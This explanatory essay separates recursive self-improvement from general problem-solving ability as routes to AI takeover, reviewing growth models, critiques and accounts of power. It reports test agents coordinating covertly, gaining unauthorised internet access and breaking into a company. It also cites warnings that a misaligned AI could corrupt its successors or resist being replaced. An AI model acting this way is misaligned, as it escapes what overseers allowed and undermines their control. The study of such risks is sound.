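# Recursive Self-Improvement and the General Ability to Overcome Obstacles as Separate Sources of AI Power

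## Two claims about where an AI's power would come from

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make more capable AI systems, which then help make even more capable ones. The general ability to overcome obstacles, or general ability for short, is the ability to reach goals in many domains despite opposition and unforeseen difficulties. People who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic often rely on both ideas, which are easy to confuse because each seems to lead to a machine that humans cannot control. However, recursive self-improvement concerns how AI systems get better, while general ability concerns what a very capable system could do, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

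### The argument in its usual form

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a compact version of the argument, which he takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Once people have a machine with intelligence like their own, it will quickly design smarter and more efficient versions, and those will design smarter ones again, until the result dwarfs human minds the way human minds dwarf a mouse's. Nobody has any special reason to expect that this machine will share human goals. Spelled out, and with the ending that the catastrophe requires, the chain runs like this:

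1. People build an AI that is good at AI research.
2. The AI improves itself or builds a better successor, and the successor does the same.
3. The loop ends in a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.
4. The superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests.
5. Nothing that humans do can stop it.

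The steps up to superintelligence rest on a claim about growth, that once AI is good enough at AI research, each gain in its capability leads to further gains and it becomes far more capable. The last step rests on a claim about power, that a sufficiently capable system can overcome whatever obstacles people put in its way. Misalignment is a separate ingredient that gives the system a reason to act against people but doesn't make it smarter or stronger.

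The two sources of power can be compared to two people. One is a student who keeps getting better at studying. She finds a better way to take notes, uses some of the time it saves to find a better way to revise, and after some years knows more than anyone around her. The other is a man who wants to open a clinic in a town where the council, the neighbours and the bank all oppose it. He finds a councillor who owes him a favour, moves the site when the neighbours sue, and raises the money from patients when the bank refuses. He may be no better at any of this at fifty than he was at thirty. The student might use her skill at studying to learn how to get things done, and she might become very good at it. She might also find that this is hard to learn from books, or that the council votes against her even after she has learned it.

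Even careful statements of the argument can skip the step from growth in intelligence to power. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) reviews the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI will then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit. The third claim attributes the destruction to the explosion itself, and none of the three separately states that being far more intelligent would make an AI able to cause it.

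More recent writers do keep the two apart. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) distinguish the very rapid development of superhuman systems from the likely use of those systems to develop technology and act in the world. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They call for urgent preparation, but grant that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because running scientific experiments, setting up supply chains for specialised materials and complying with regulation all take time.

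### Good's argument and where it stops

The growth claim goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would unquestionably be an "intelligence explosion", that human intelligence would be "left far behind", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

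James Barrat reprints the passage in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, and notes that writers who quote it frequently leave off the end of the final sentence, which says that all this holds only if the machine proves "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. So Good did not take control for granted, but he did not argue that people would lose it either. His conclusion compares only intellects, and his premises don't cover the resources a machine would command, the number of people working against it or how long it would need to carry out a plan. Getting from "left far behind" to "defeated" requires a premise that he did not supply.

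By Good's definition, the machine already surpasses humans in *all* intellectual activities before it designs anything and the explosion begins. He never considers a machine that is good only at designing machines, so his argument cannot show that such a machine would become good at everything else. A machine's ability to design a better one also does not imply that improvements will come faster and faster. Later writers have tried to close this gap with mathematical growth models.

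Good's other writings describe how he expected the machines to influence the world. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He predicted that this would lead to an "explosive development in science", meaning far faster progress than any science had ever seen. The machines would also offer political and economic suggestions. Good treated them as oracles, wanted a single one of them under the control of the United Nations, and expected the robots they designed to take orders from people. This kind of influence depends on people asking for advice and following it, which is very different from being able to prevail against people who refuse.

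In a note added to the same essay, an editor raised an early doubt about how much intelligence can achieve. The editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them, and that human scientists might keep an advantage where the useful clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the concern has lasted.

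In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problems people had handed over to them. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In this scenario, the machines have the power to exterminate people because people gave them the work. By 1998 he had become much gloomier. Barrat found a biographical note from that year in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He reasoned that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. This claim about rivalry between states does not follow from his 1965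 argument.

The expectation that machines would take control is older than Good's intelligence explosion. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists Turing's 1951 view that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. It lists Good's explosion separately, under 1959. Turing also described ways in which machines might learn and improve, so his claim was not purely about power, but the loop of machines designing better machines was Good's contribution.

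### The terms

Some definitions of "recursive self-improvement" are stricter than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Others define it more broadly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, so long as the improvements made in one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The broad sense is more useful here because it covers the case in which humans still do part of the work. But in that sense a modest amount of recursive self-improvement may already be happening, so someone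 who learns only that it is happening learns very little about how far or how fast it will go.

An intelligence explosion, which some writers call FOOM, is recursive self-improvement that runs fast enough to produce a very large rise in capability in a short time. Chan and colleagues describe it as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, by whatever means, and it can be fast or slow, smooth or abrupt. A takeoff could happen without an explosion if, for example, human researchers carried AI past the human level over several decades with little help from AI systems.

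That passage ends at superintelligence, where the two claims are most often blurred. The definition covers performance on cognitive tasks and leaves open what the system can achieve in the world. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer saw how much it leaves open at a meeting of AI safety researchers in October 2026, where his working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), his account of the meeting, describes suggestions that ranged from repairing weak spots in computer security to making sure that an AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer attributes this range to the different outcomes the participants had in mind. The process might fizzle out. If it did not, some imagined a much more powerful version of present AI, which easily hacks systems and proves theorems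 but hardly acts outside the digital domain. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots directly, and others AI that understands the world in a way humans cannot comprehend.

Conitzer is reporting his own impression of one working group, but its members agreed that recursive self-improvement was urgent and still had no common view of what the resulting system could do. He adds that he is not sure who in the world has thought much about which of these outcomes to expect. He also points to a passage in Anthropic's essay suggesting that recursive improvement alone implies no immediate change in industrial production, social organisation or how markets function, since greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. The passage is limited as evidence because it concerns only immediate change, it comes from a company that builds these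 systems, and the same essay encourages work on ways to slow down or pause the technology. It does show that people can expect recursive self-improvement and still doubt that the world will change as fast as the AI improves.

General ability is the ability to overcome many kinds of obstacles by trying different approaches when a plan meets resistance. A commenter on Max Harms's post *Contra Collier on IABIED* gave a good informal description of it as the ability to "look at problems, and generate ways of solving them until you succeed". A chess program that beats every human has a superhuman skill but no general ability, because it can't deal with obstacles outside chess, such as someone unplugging it.

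Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against resistance. General ability is one source of power, but so are money, weapons, legal authority and other people's trust, and an AI could be given any of these, as Good's oracles would have been. Takeover capability is enough power to take control from humanity, given the resistance actually met. In the same discussion under Harms's post, Clara Collier called taking over the world "a two-place function". Her review *More Was Possible* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She meant that no level of intelligence is sufficient by itself, because the result also depends on how people, including people working with other AI systems, respond. In her view, there is a wide range of capability in which AI would exceed human experts but still be unable to overthrow humanity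 on its own. The width of that range is disputed, but her framing is sound either way.

Misalignment can affect an AI's growth as well as its motives. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An AI that cares about its own goals has the same reason as its makers to worry about what its successor will want.

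### Three questions

Splitting the argument in this way raises three questions, and the case for catastrophe looks quite different depending on how one answers them.

If ordinary engineering can produce an AI that gets past most obstacles without self-improvement, then keeping AI systems out of AI research would not remove the danger. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that gives some reason to consider this possibility. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Their assignment was to pass the tests, not to build better AI. However, they got around only the security of a test environment and one company, which is far less than humanity could put in the way of a takeover.

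The usual argument assumes that self-improvement brings general ability, but a loop improves only the abilities its changes affect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a change to one component need not raise a system's general research ability, let alone its abilities outside research. Chan and colleagues likewise think that AI could become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally. The opposing view is that AI research is itself broad and difficult, full of unforeseen obstacles, so a system that could do all of it would already have much of what it needs elsewhere.

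Does the argument for catastrophe need both claims? In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as an open question, separate from how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system. If that is right, evidence about the speed of self-improvement cannot complete the argument on its own. But the claim about power may be enough by itself, in which case showing that an intelligence explosion is unlikely would show that people have more time, not that they are safe.

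## What recursive self-improvement is and how fast it could run

The likelihood of an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each round takes. Both vary widely, because the term "recursive self-improvement" covers loops that work in quite different ways.

### The forms of the loop

In the oldest version of recursive self-improvement, an AI edits its own source code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term in the 2000s, had in mind a seed AI, a small and well-understood program designed to improve itself. It would find a clumsy part of its code and rewrite it, and the rewritten program would be better at finding the next one. Editing a program takes little time, so this loop could run very fast.

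Present AI systems don't fit this picture well. A large language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which a training process sets automatically. Nobody can yet read them the way a programmer reads code. The code that runs the training is much shorter, and an AI could improve it, but finding out whether a change works usually means training a model again. An AI can still edit itself directly in some ways. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published in August 2026 with the research organisation Forethought, mentions an AI that finds ways to train its own weights further and an AI that modifies its harness, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and instructions. Rewriting a harness can take seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly because the model inside it stays the same.

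An AI could also design and train a new system, which would then design the one after it. This is the loop that Good described, and it is much slower than editing a program, since training a leading model takes three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI in this loop could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

In the most modest version, which is already under way, people run the research and AI systems do a growing share of it. Anthropic put that share at 26 per cent in August 2026, counting work that needed only high-level supervision. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system rather than a single AI, and uses the term "operational closure" for how completely AI contributions flow back into further research. Closure can be high even with many people involved, if they check and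 adopt the AI's contributions efficiently. A laboratory whose staff approve each morning what AI systems produced overnight might have a tighter feedback loop than one with a fully autonomous AI that waits months for every training run.

The loops also differ in what they improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates improvements to software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and Forethought expects AI to automate it first, whereas producing more chips requires new factories. Ord's range of delays runs from seconds for a harness to months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training) and decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Even if better software alone could not keep progress accelerating, AI that also designed better chips might. Most recent models concern the software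 loop and treat the supply of chips as fixed or slow to change.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a simple formula for the speed of the loop:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one point. These definitions make the formula true almost by definition. If ten units of effort go in each month and each point of intelligence takes five, the system gains two points a month. The important question is how the two quantities change as the system becomes more intelligent.

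Bostrom assumes that effort grows with intelligence, because the AI contributes to its own design. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) splits this effort into a fixed part from the developers and a part proportional to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence eventually grows linearly. Benthall points out that Bostrom does not mention this possibility.

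Bostrom's own scenario instead assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that each further point is half as hard to gain for a system twice as intelligent. Growth is then hyperbolic, meaning that intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in this scenario intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. These figures assume that the developers alone would have doubled the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the AI starts out contributing as much design effort as they do. This extreme result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance, and Bostrom gives no units for measuring recalcitrance.

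### The power-law model

More recent work uses an equation that covers slow and explosive growth alike:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of the AI's capability, and dA/dt is how fast A is growing. The constant k scales the speed of progress, and the returns exponent r determines how strongly that speed depends on A. Doubling A doubles the speed when r is 1, raises it by about 41 per cent when r is 0.5, and multiplies it by about 2.8 when r is 1.5.

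Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 1 per year. Three systems with different values of r then begin improving at exactly the same speed:

| Time since start | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 23 months | 3.8 | 6.8 | 576 |
| 24 months | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The first column follows the formula A = (1 + t/2)², with t in years, and the second is exponential growth, A = e^t. The last follows A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which grows without limit as t approaches 2. With r at 1.5, A takes a year to go from 1 to 4, six months to go from 4 to 16 and three months to go from 16 to 64. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into two years.

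But after six months the three systems are almost level, and ordinary, noisy benchmark scores would not show which of them was about to explode. Even when r is above 1, the explosion may be years away. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives a general limit on the time to infinity. With the starting values used here, that limit is 1/(r − 1) years, which is two years for r = 1.5 and ten years for r = 1.1. If r is 1 or less and the pace has an upper bound, A never reaches infinity.

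Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real system would reach infinity. They expect growth to level off at some point, as exponential growth always does, and claim only that a hyperbola describes a substantial part of the rise. Even if the hyperbola fits for only a few months, capability might increase enormously in that time.

### Where the exponent comes from

The usual way of arriving at r borrows from economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of technological progress, the semi-endogenous growth model, in which the growth of ideas depends on how many people look for them and on how many have already been found:

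dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling their number may not double what they achieve. The exponent β (beta) is above zero to reflect ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

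If the number of researchers is constant, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1. Progress then continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to steady growth in the number of researchers.

The picture changes once AI systems do the research. Let A measure the computational efficiency of the AI, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing. The research workforce is then the amount of computing, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

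dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If the amount of computing stays fixed, everything in the last pair of brackets before A is a constant, so this is the power-law model with r = 1 + λ − β, and r exceeds 1 only if λ exceeds β.

One doubling of A shows why. The same computers can now run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. The remaining ideas are also harder to find, which multiplies the rate of percentage growth by 1/2^β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.4, the net effect is that the growth rate rises by about a third with every doubling. With the two values swapped, it falls by about a quarter each time and progress peters out. Returns diminish in both cases, but growth accelerates only if they diminish more slowly than the workforce grows.

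### Why the length of a cycle matters

The power-law model treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped to produce the next. But an AI that finds a better training method benefits from it only after someone trains a model with it. Ord calls the time one cycle takes the generation time, and shows that if it is fixed, A cannot have a vertical asymptote, a date by which A has passed every finite level. Only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

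In the worked example, if r stays at 1.5 but the AI collects its gains in one lump each year, A is 2 after the first year, 4.8 after the second, 15 after the third, 76 after the fourth and 740 after the fifth. This is still faster than exponential growth, because A roughly doubles in the first year and grows almost tenfold in the fifth. But after two years, when A became infinite in the continuous model, A is only 4.8 here.

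A vertical asymptote therefore requires cycles that shorten quickly enough. Ord uses a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers work to double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster researchers need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Any minimum cycle time, however short, would rule out the asymptote, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real cycle times can come arbitrarily close to zero, since each kind of improvement seems to need some minimum amount of time.

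He thinks it more plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over work from people and the cycles get shorter, then settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and later level off as the system nears some limit. This is less dramatic than a singularity but may be no easier to live through. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

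Ord's analysis also implies that measuring r can't settle whether an explosion will happen. An asymptote in growth depends on the whole curve, including levels that no system has reached. A value above 1 over some stretch is therefore evidence of an explosion, but a value below 1 doesn't rule one out.

### More labour or more intelligence

The derivation of r worked only because A stood for efficiency. When A doubles, the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, each as clever as before. Ord therefore thinks these models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was the better use of their time.

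Economists have good reason to use efficiency, since nobody agrees on how to put numbers on intelligence. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have risen exponentially. Either description is fair, and the choice doesn't affect whether there is an asymptote, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

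The choice of measure matters when one measure has a ceiling and the other has none. A system's average time between mistakes goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100 per cent, yet a perfectly reliable calculator is not infinitely intelligent. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon, a widely used measure from the testing organisation METR that tracks the length of the tasks an AI can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks like those in the test, but it might still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity. Even unlimited computing might not produce excellence in fields where answers cannot be checked automatically, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers.

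### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that AI could have general intelligence and come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that its growth would then accelerate until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calculates that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. An intelligence explosion would have to be much faster than that, and it would have to last. He recalls a well-known 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population to a hyperbola and predicted an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected instead that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

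Thorstad thinks a claim this strong starts out improbable and needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower growth. One is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold. Thorstad doesn't expect AI researchers to escape this problem, because the easy discoveries run out whether humans or AIs are looking for them.

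Bottlenecks could also slow self-improvement. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Hardware faces physical and financial limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

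Thorstad also criticizes an argument for an intelligence explosion by the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. If so, greater intelligence does not always bring a greater ability to improve AI, even in people.

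Bostrom's argument that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises is also weak. He supported it by supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of these systems every 18 months, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and a chip's capacity isn't intelligence. Thorstad concludes that the record suggests rising recalcitrance, in which case Bostrom's own equation would not support even exponential growth. This objection seems decisive against the scenario in which AI goes from one doubling to infinity within 18 months, but less clearly so against the newer models, which do not assume that improvement gets easier.

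### The replies

The fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out explosive growth. The newer models already include diminishing returns, in the form of β, and still allow explosive growth if λ is larger than β. In Thorstad's own example, Moore's law implies about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, a rise of more than two million times, and an eighteenfold increase in research effort was enough to sustain it. These figures imply that β is only about a fifth of λ. If the research workforce had grown in step with the chips, as it would if AI systems running on those chips did the research, it would have grown millions of times over instead of eighteen. Semiconductor research is an imperfect guide, since it also needed laboratories and factories that extra AI workers would not provide, and software may behave differently.

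For AI research itself, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields. Ho and Whitfill's measure, the "returns to research effort", is usually the ratio of λ to β. It differs from the exponent 1 + λ − β, although both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Their central estimates of the ratio lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, the ratio stayed at these levels and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

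Thorstad's argument has more force on the condition "no other bottleneck". *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay first posted on a blog, uses the same arithmetic, in which automating half of the tasks in AI research is roughly like doubling the staff, and automating 90 per cent is like having ten times as many. Beyond that point the limit is computing, because many AI researchers would have more ideas than chips to test them on. Chan and colleagues report that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they do. They also cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which automation that advances fast enough can outrun the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate. That model covers hardware as well as software, and there is little data on which tasks will remain hard.

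*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is strong enough at present to sustain itself. It describes two ways in which better algorithms affect further progress. Earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. If the two effects together exceed 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing. The second effect is a product of several factors, so a low value for any one of them shrinks it. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, the paper calculates that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Its rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9 per cent, so the loop does not yet sustain itself. But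 the figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The estimates from Chan and colleagues are consistent with this, because they describe a world in which AI does all of the research.

Thorstad's claim that performance grows only linearly is his most vulnerable argument, because it depends on the scale used to measure performance. Two of his examples, chess and Go, use Elo ratings, and linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. He could fairly reply that people who prefer to measure the odds still have to show that a large number on that scale brings the abilities they fear, which they can't do with the growth models.

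His critique is still strongest against the claim he set out to refute, a rise that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. It is much weaker against the possibility that several years of progress happen in one year. He sets aside the more modest economic claims as contentious but deserving serious consideration, and several of the newer models fall into that category.

### The missing variable

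None of these equations contains a quantity for power over the world. In the economic models, A is efficiency. Jafari and colleagues measure capability by how far an AI's errors fall on a set of benchmarks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses research capability, which it says is "not a universal scalar measure of intelligence". Cunningham and colleagues come closest to including effects on the world, with a separate equation for economic output, but they allow that AI could improve rapidly at the narrow skills AI research needs and much less at the broad ones most valuable work requires.

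The growth models also leave out Collier's point that a takeover depends on how people respond. They don't represent opponents, so r is the same whether one company or every government on Earth is trying to stop the AI. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would still have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game with the odds against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic situation or one full of other agents. He adds that self-improvement might stop well short of optimal reasoning, which is a reason not to assume perfect rationality when predicting its results.

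Bostrom makes a separate assumption about how much power a superintelligence would have. Benthall lists the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom attributes to it: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The equation for the speed of improvement covers only the first. Benthall provisionally accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would determine the fate of the world. He argues only that it could not become that intelligent by modifying itself, mainly because it could not generate new data that way. Thorstad, however, questions the superpowers. He thinks that doubts about explosive growth are also doubts about how far such abilities would extend, and that people who predict a catastrophe still need to show that an AI would be able to cause one as well as want to.

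## What it means to be able to overcome obstacles

Thorstad wants evidence that an AI could cause a catastrophe as well as want to. This evidence would have to be about general ability. Everyday words such as "smart", "capable" and "powerful" make such evidence hard to interpret, because each can mean several things.

### Skill, general ability, power and takeover

A general ability to overcome obstacles has to work across many domains, against unforeseen difficulties, and against opposition. A chess program lacks it because it operates in only one domain. An autopilot that can only follow procedures its engineers wrote in advance can't handle unforeseen difficulties, and a robot that can cross any terrain but stops when somebody puts a fence in front of it can't handle opposition. Opposition is usually harder to deal with than terrain because opponents notice what an agent is doing and change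 their defences.

Comparisons of general ability must also hold resources equal. A billionaire can get a planning decision reversed more easily than a bus driver without being better at solving problems. A fair test would give two agents the same money, tools, contacts and time, set them the same wide range of goals against the same opponents, and count how often each succeeds. If two people with equal savings try to open clinics in the same hostile town, the one who usually finds a way has more general ability than the one who usually gives up after the first refusal, at least for goals of this kind. General ability comes in degrees, with no obvious point at which an agent starts to have it.

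| | What it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skill | Performance on some kind of mental task, such as proving theorems | The agent and the task |
| General ability | Success across many goals when difficulties and opponents get in the way, with resources held equal | The agent, and the range of goals and opponents in the comparison |
| Power | Being able to bring about outcomes, including against resistance | General ability, but also money, position, allies, legal authority and the strength of the resistance |
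| Takeover capability | Enough power to take control from humanity | All of the above, and how people and their AI systems respond |

Skill in one field, general ability to overcome obstacles, and power do not always occur together. A brilliant mathematician may be bad at getting a leaking roof repaired. A resourceful refugee may have great general ability but very little power, while an heir may own a chain of newspapers but be unable to run a corner shop. Several governments have enormous power, but none could take control of humanity.

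The six "cognitive superpowers" in chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* belong in different rows of this table. Hacking and technology research are skills. Strategizing, which for Bostrom includes overcoming intelligent opposition on the way to distant goals, is close to general ability. Economic productivity matters to him because it earns money that can buy influence, so it turns skill into power. Calling them all "superpowers" hides these differences and implies that being far better than people at a task is enough to make a system powerful. But even the best hacker needs a network connection and a target that runs on computers, and social manipulation works only on people who will listen.

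### Power as a range of possible outcomes

The philosophy paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power more exactly, as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, in which some branches are the agent's choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. Each of the agent's possible plans assigns a probability to every final outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The more lotteries an agent can choose from, the more power it has.

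Suppose the man who wants to open a clinic can either apply to the bank, which gives him a 20 per cent chance of success, or do nothing, which gives him none. By choosing between these at random, he can also get any probability in between. Then he finds patients who are willing to lend him money, which raises his best chance, so he can now get any probability up to 60 per cent. His new set of lotteries contains all of the old set and more, so his power has grown in the first of Tarsney's three senses, inclusion.

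The second sense, interiority, requires the new set to extend the old one in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants. Money comes close to this, because it would help the man whether he wanted to open a clinic, open a bakery or stop someone else's clinic from opening. The third sense, permuted inclusion, ignores which outcomes an agent can influence. If a neighbour can give a bakery a 60 per cent chance but can do nothing for the clinic, she has as much power in this sense as the man does.

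Tarsney uses these definitions to work out whether agents with randomly chosen goals would seek power. They would be more likely than not to choose the option that gives them more power in the first sense, and almost certain to choose the one that gives them more in the second. The result is weaker for the third sense, where they would be at least as likely to choose more power as less. He acknowledges that real choices rarely fit the first two senses, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others.

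Wanting power is also different from being able to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the example of money, which would help Thorstad reach many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that predictions of catastrophe have to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point where humanity permanently lost control, a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. An AI with great general ability might know how to overcome people's resistance and refuse to do it.

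Tarsney's framework also represents resistance, through the probabilities on the chance branches. These describe the world around the agent, including how likely the bank is to lend and the neighbours are to sue. If the council becomes more hostile, those probabilities change and the man can no longer reach some of his lotteries, so he loses power without becoming any less clever.

### The two-place function

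Collier's "two-place function" applies the same idea to the whole of humanity, with the AI's ability and the resistance it meets as the two inputs. In the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she rejected the idea that there is "a certain IQ at which a system is capable of world domination".

One kind of resistance comes from nature. Stories of AI takeover often rely on advanced bioengineering, but the biologists Collier spoke to were extremely sceptical that this would be possible without many rounds of experiments, which would take a long time to set up. The other kind comes from people, and it will change over time. AI will keep improving until the first superintelligence arrives, so the world that faces it will probably look quite different from today's.

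Two claims about ability and resistance are easy to confuse. The first is that for any given set of defences, some level of ability would be enough to get past them. The second is that a single level of ability would be enough to get past any defences. Similarly, there may be a burglar for every lock but no burglar who can open every lock. Collier objects to the second claim. People who expect a takeover need only the first, together with the prediction that AI systems' ability will grow faster than the defences against them.

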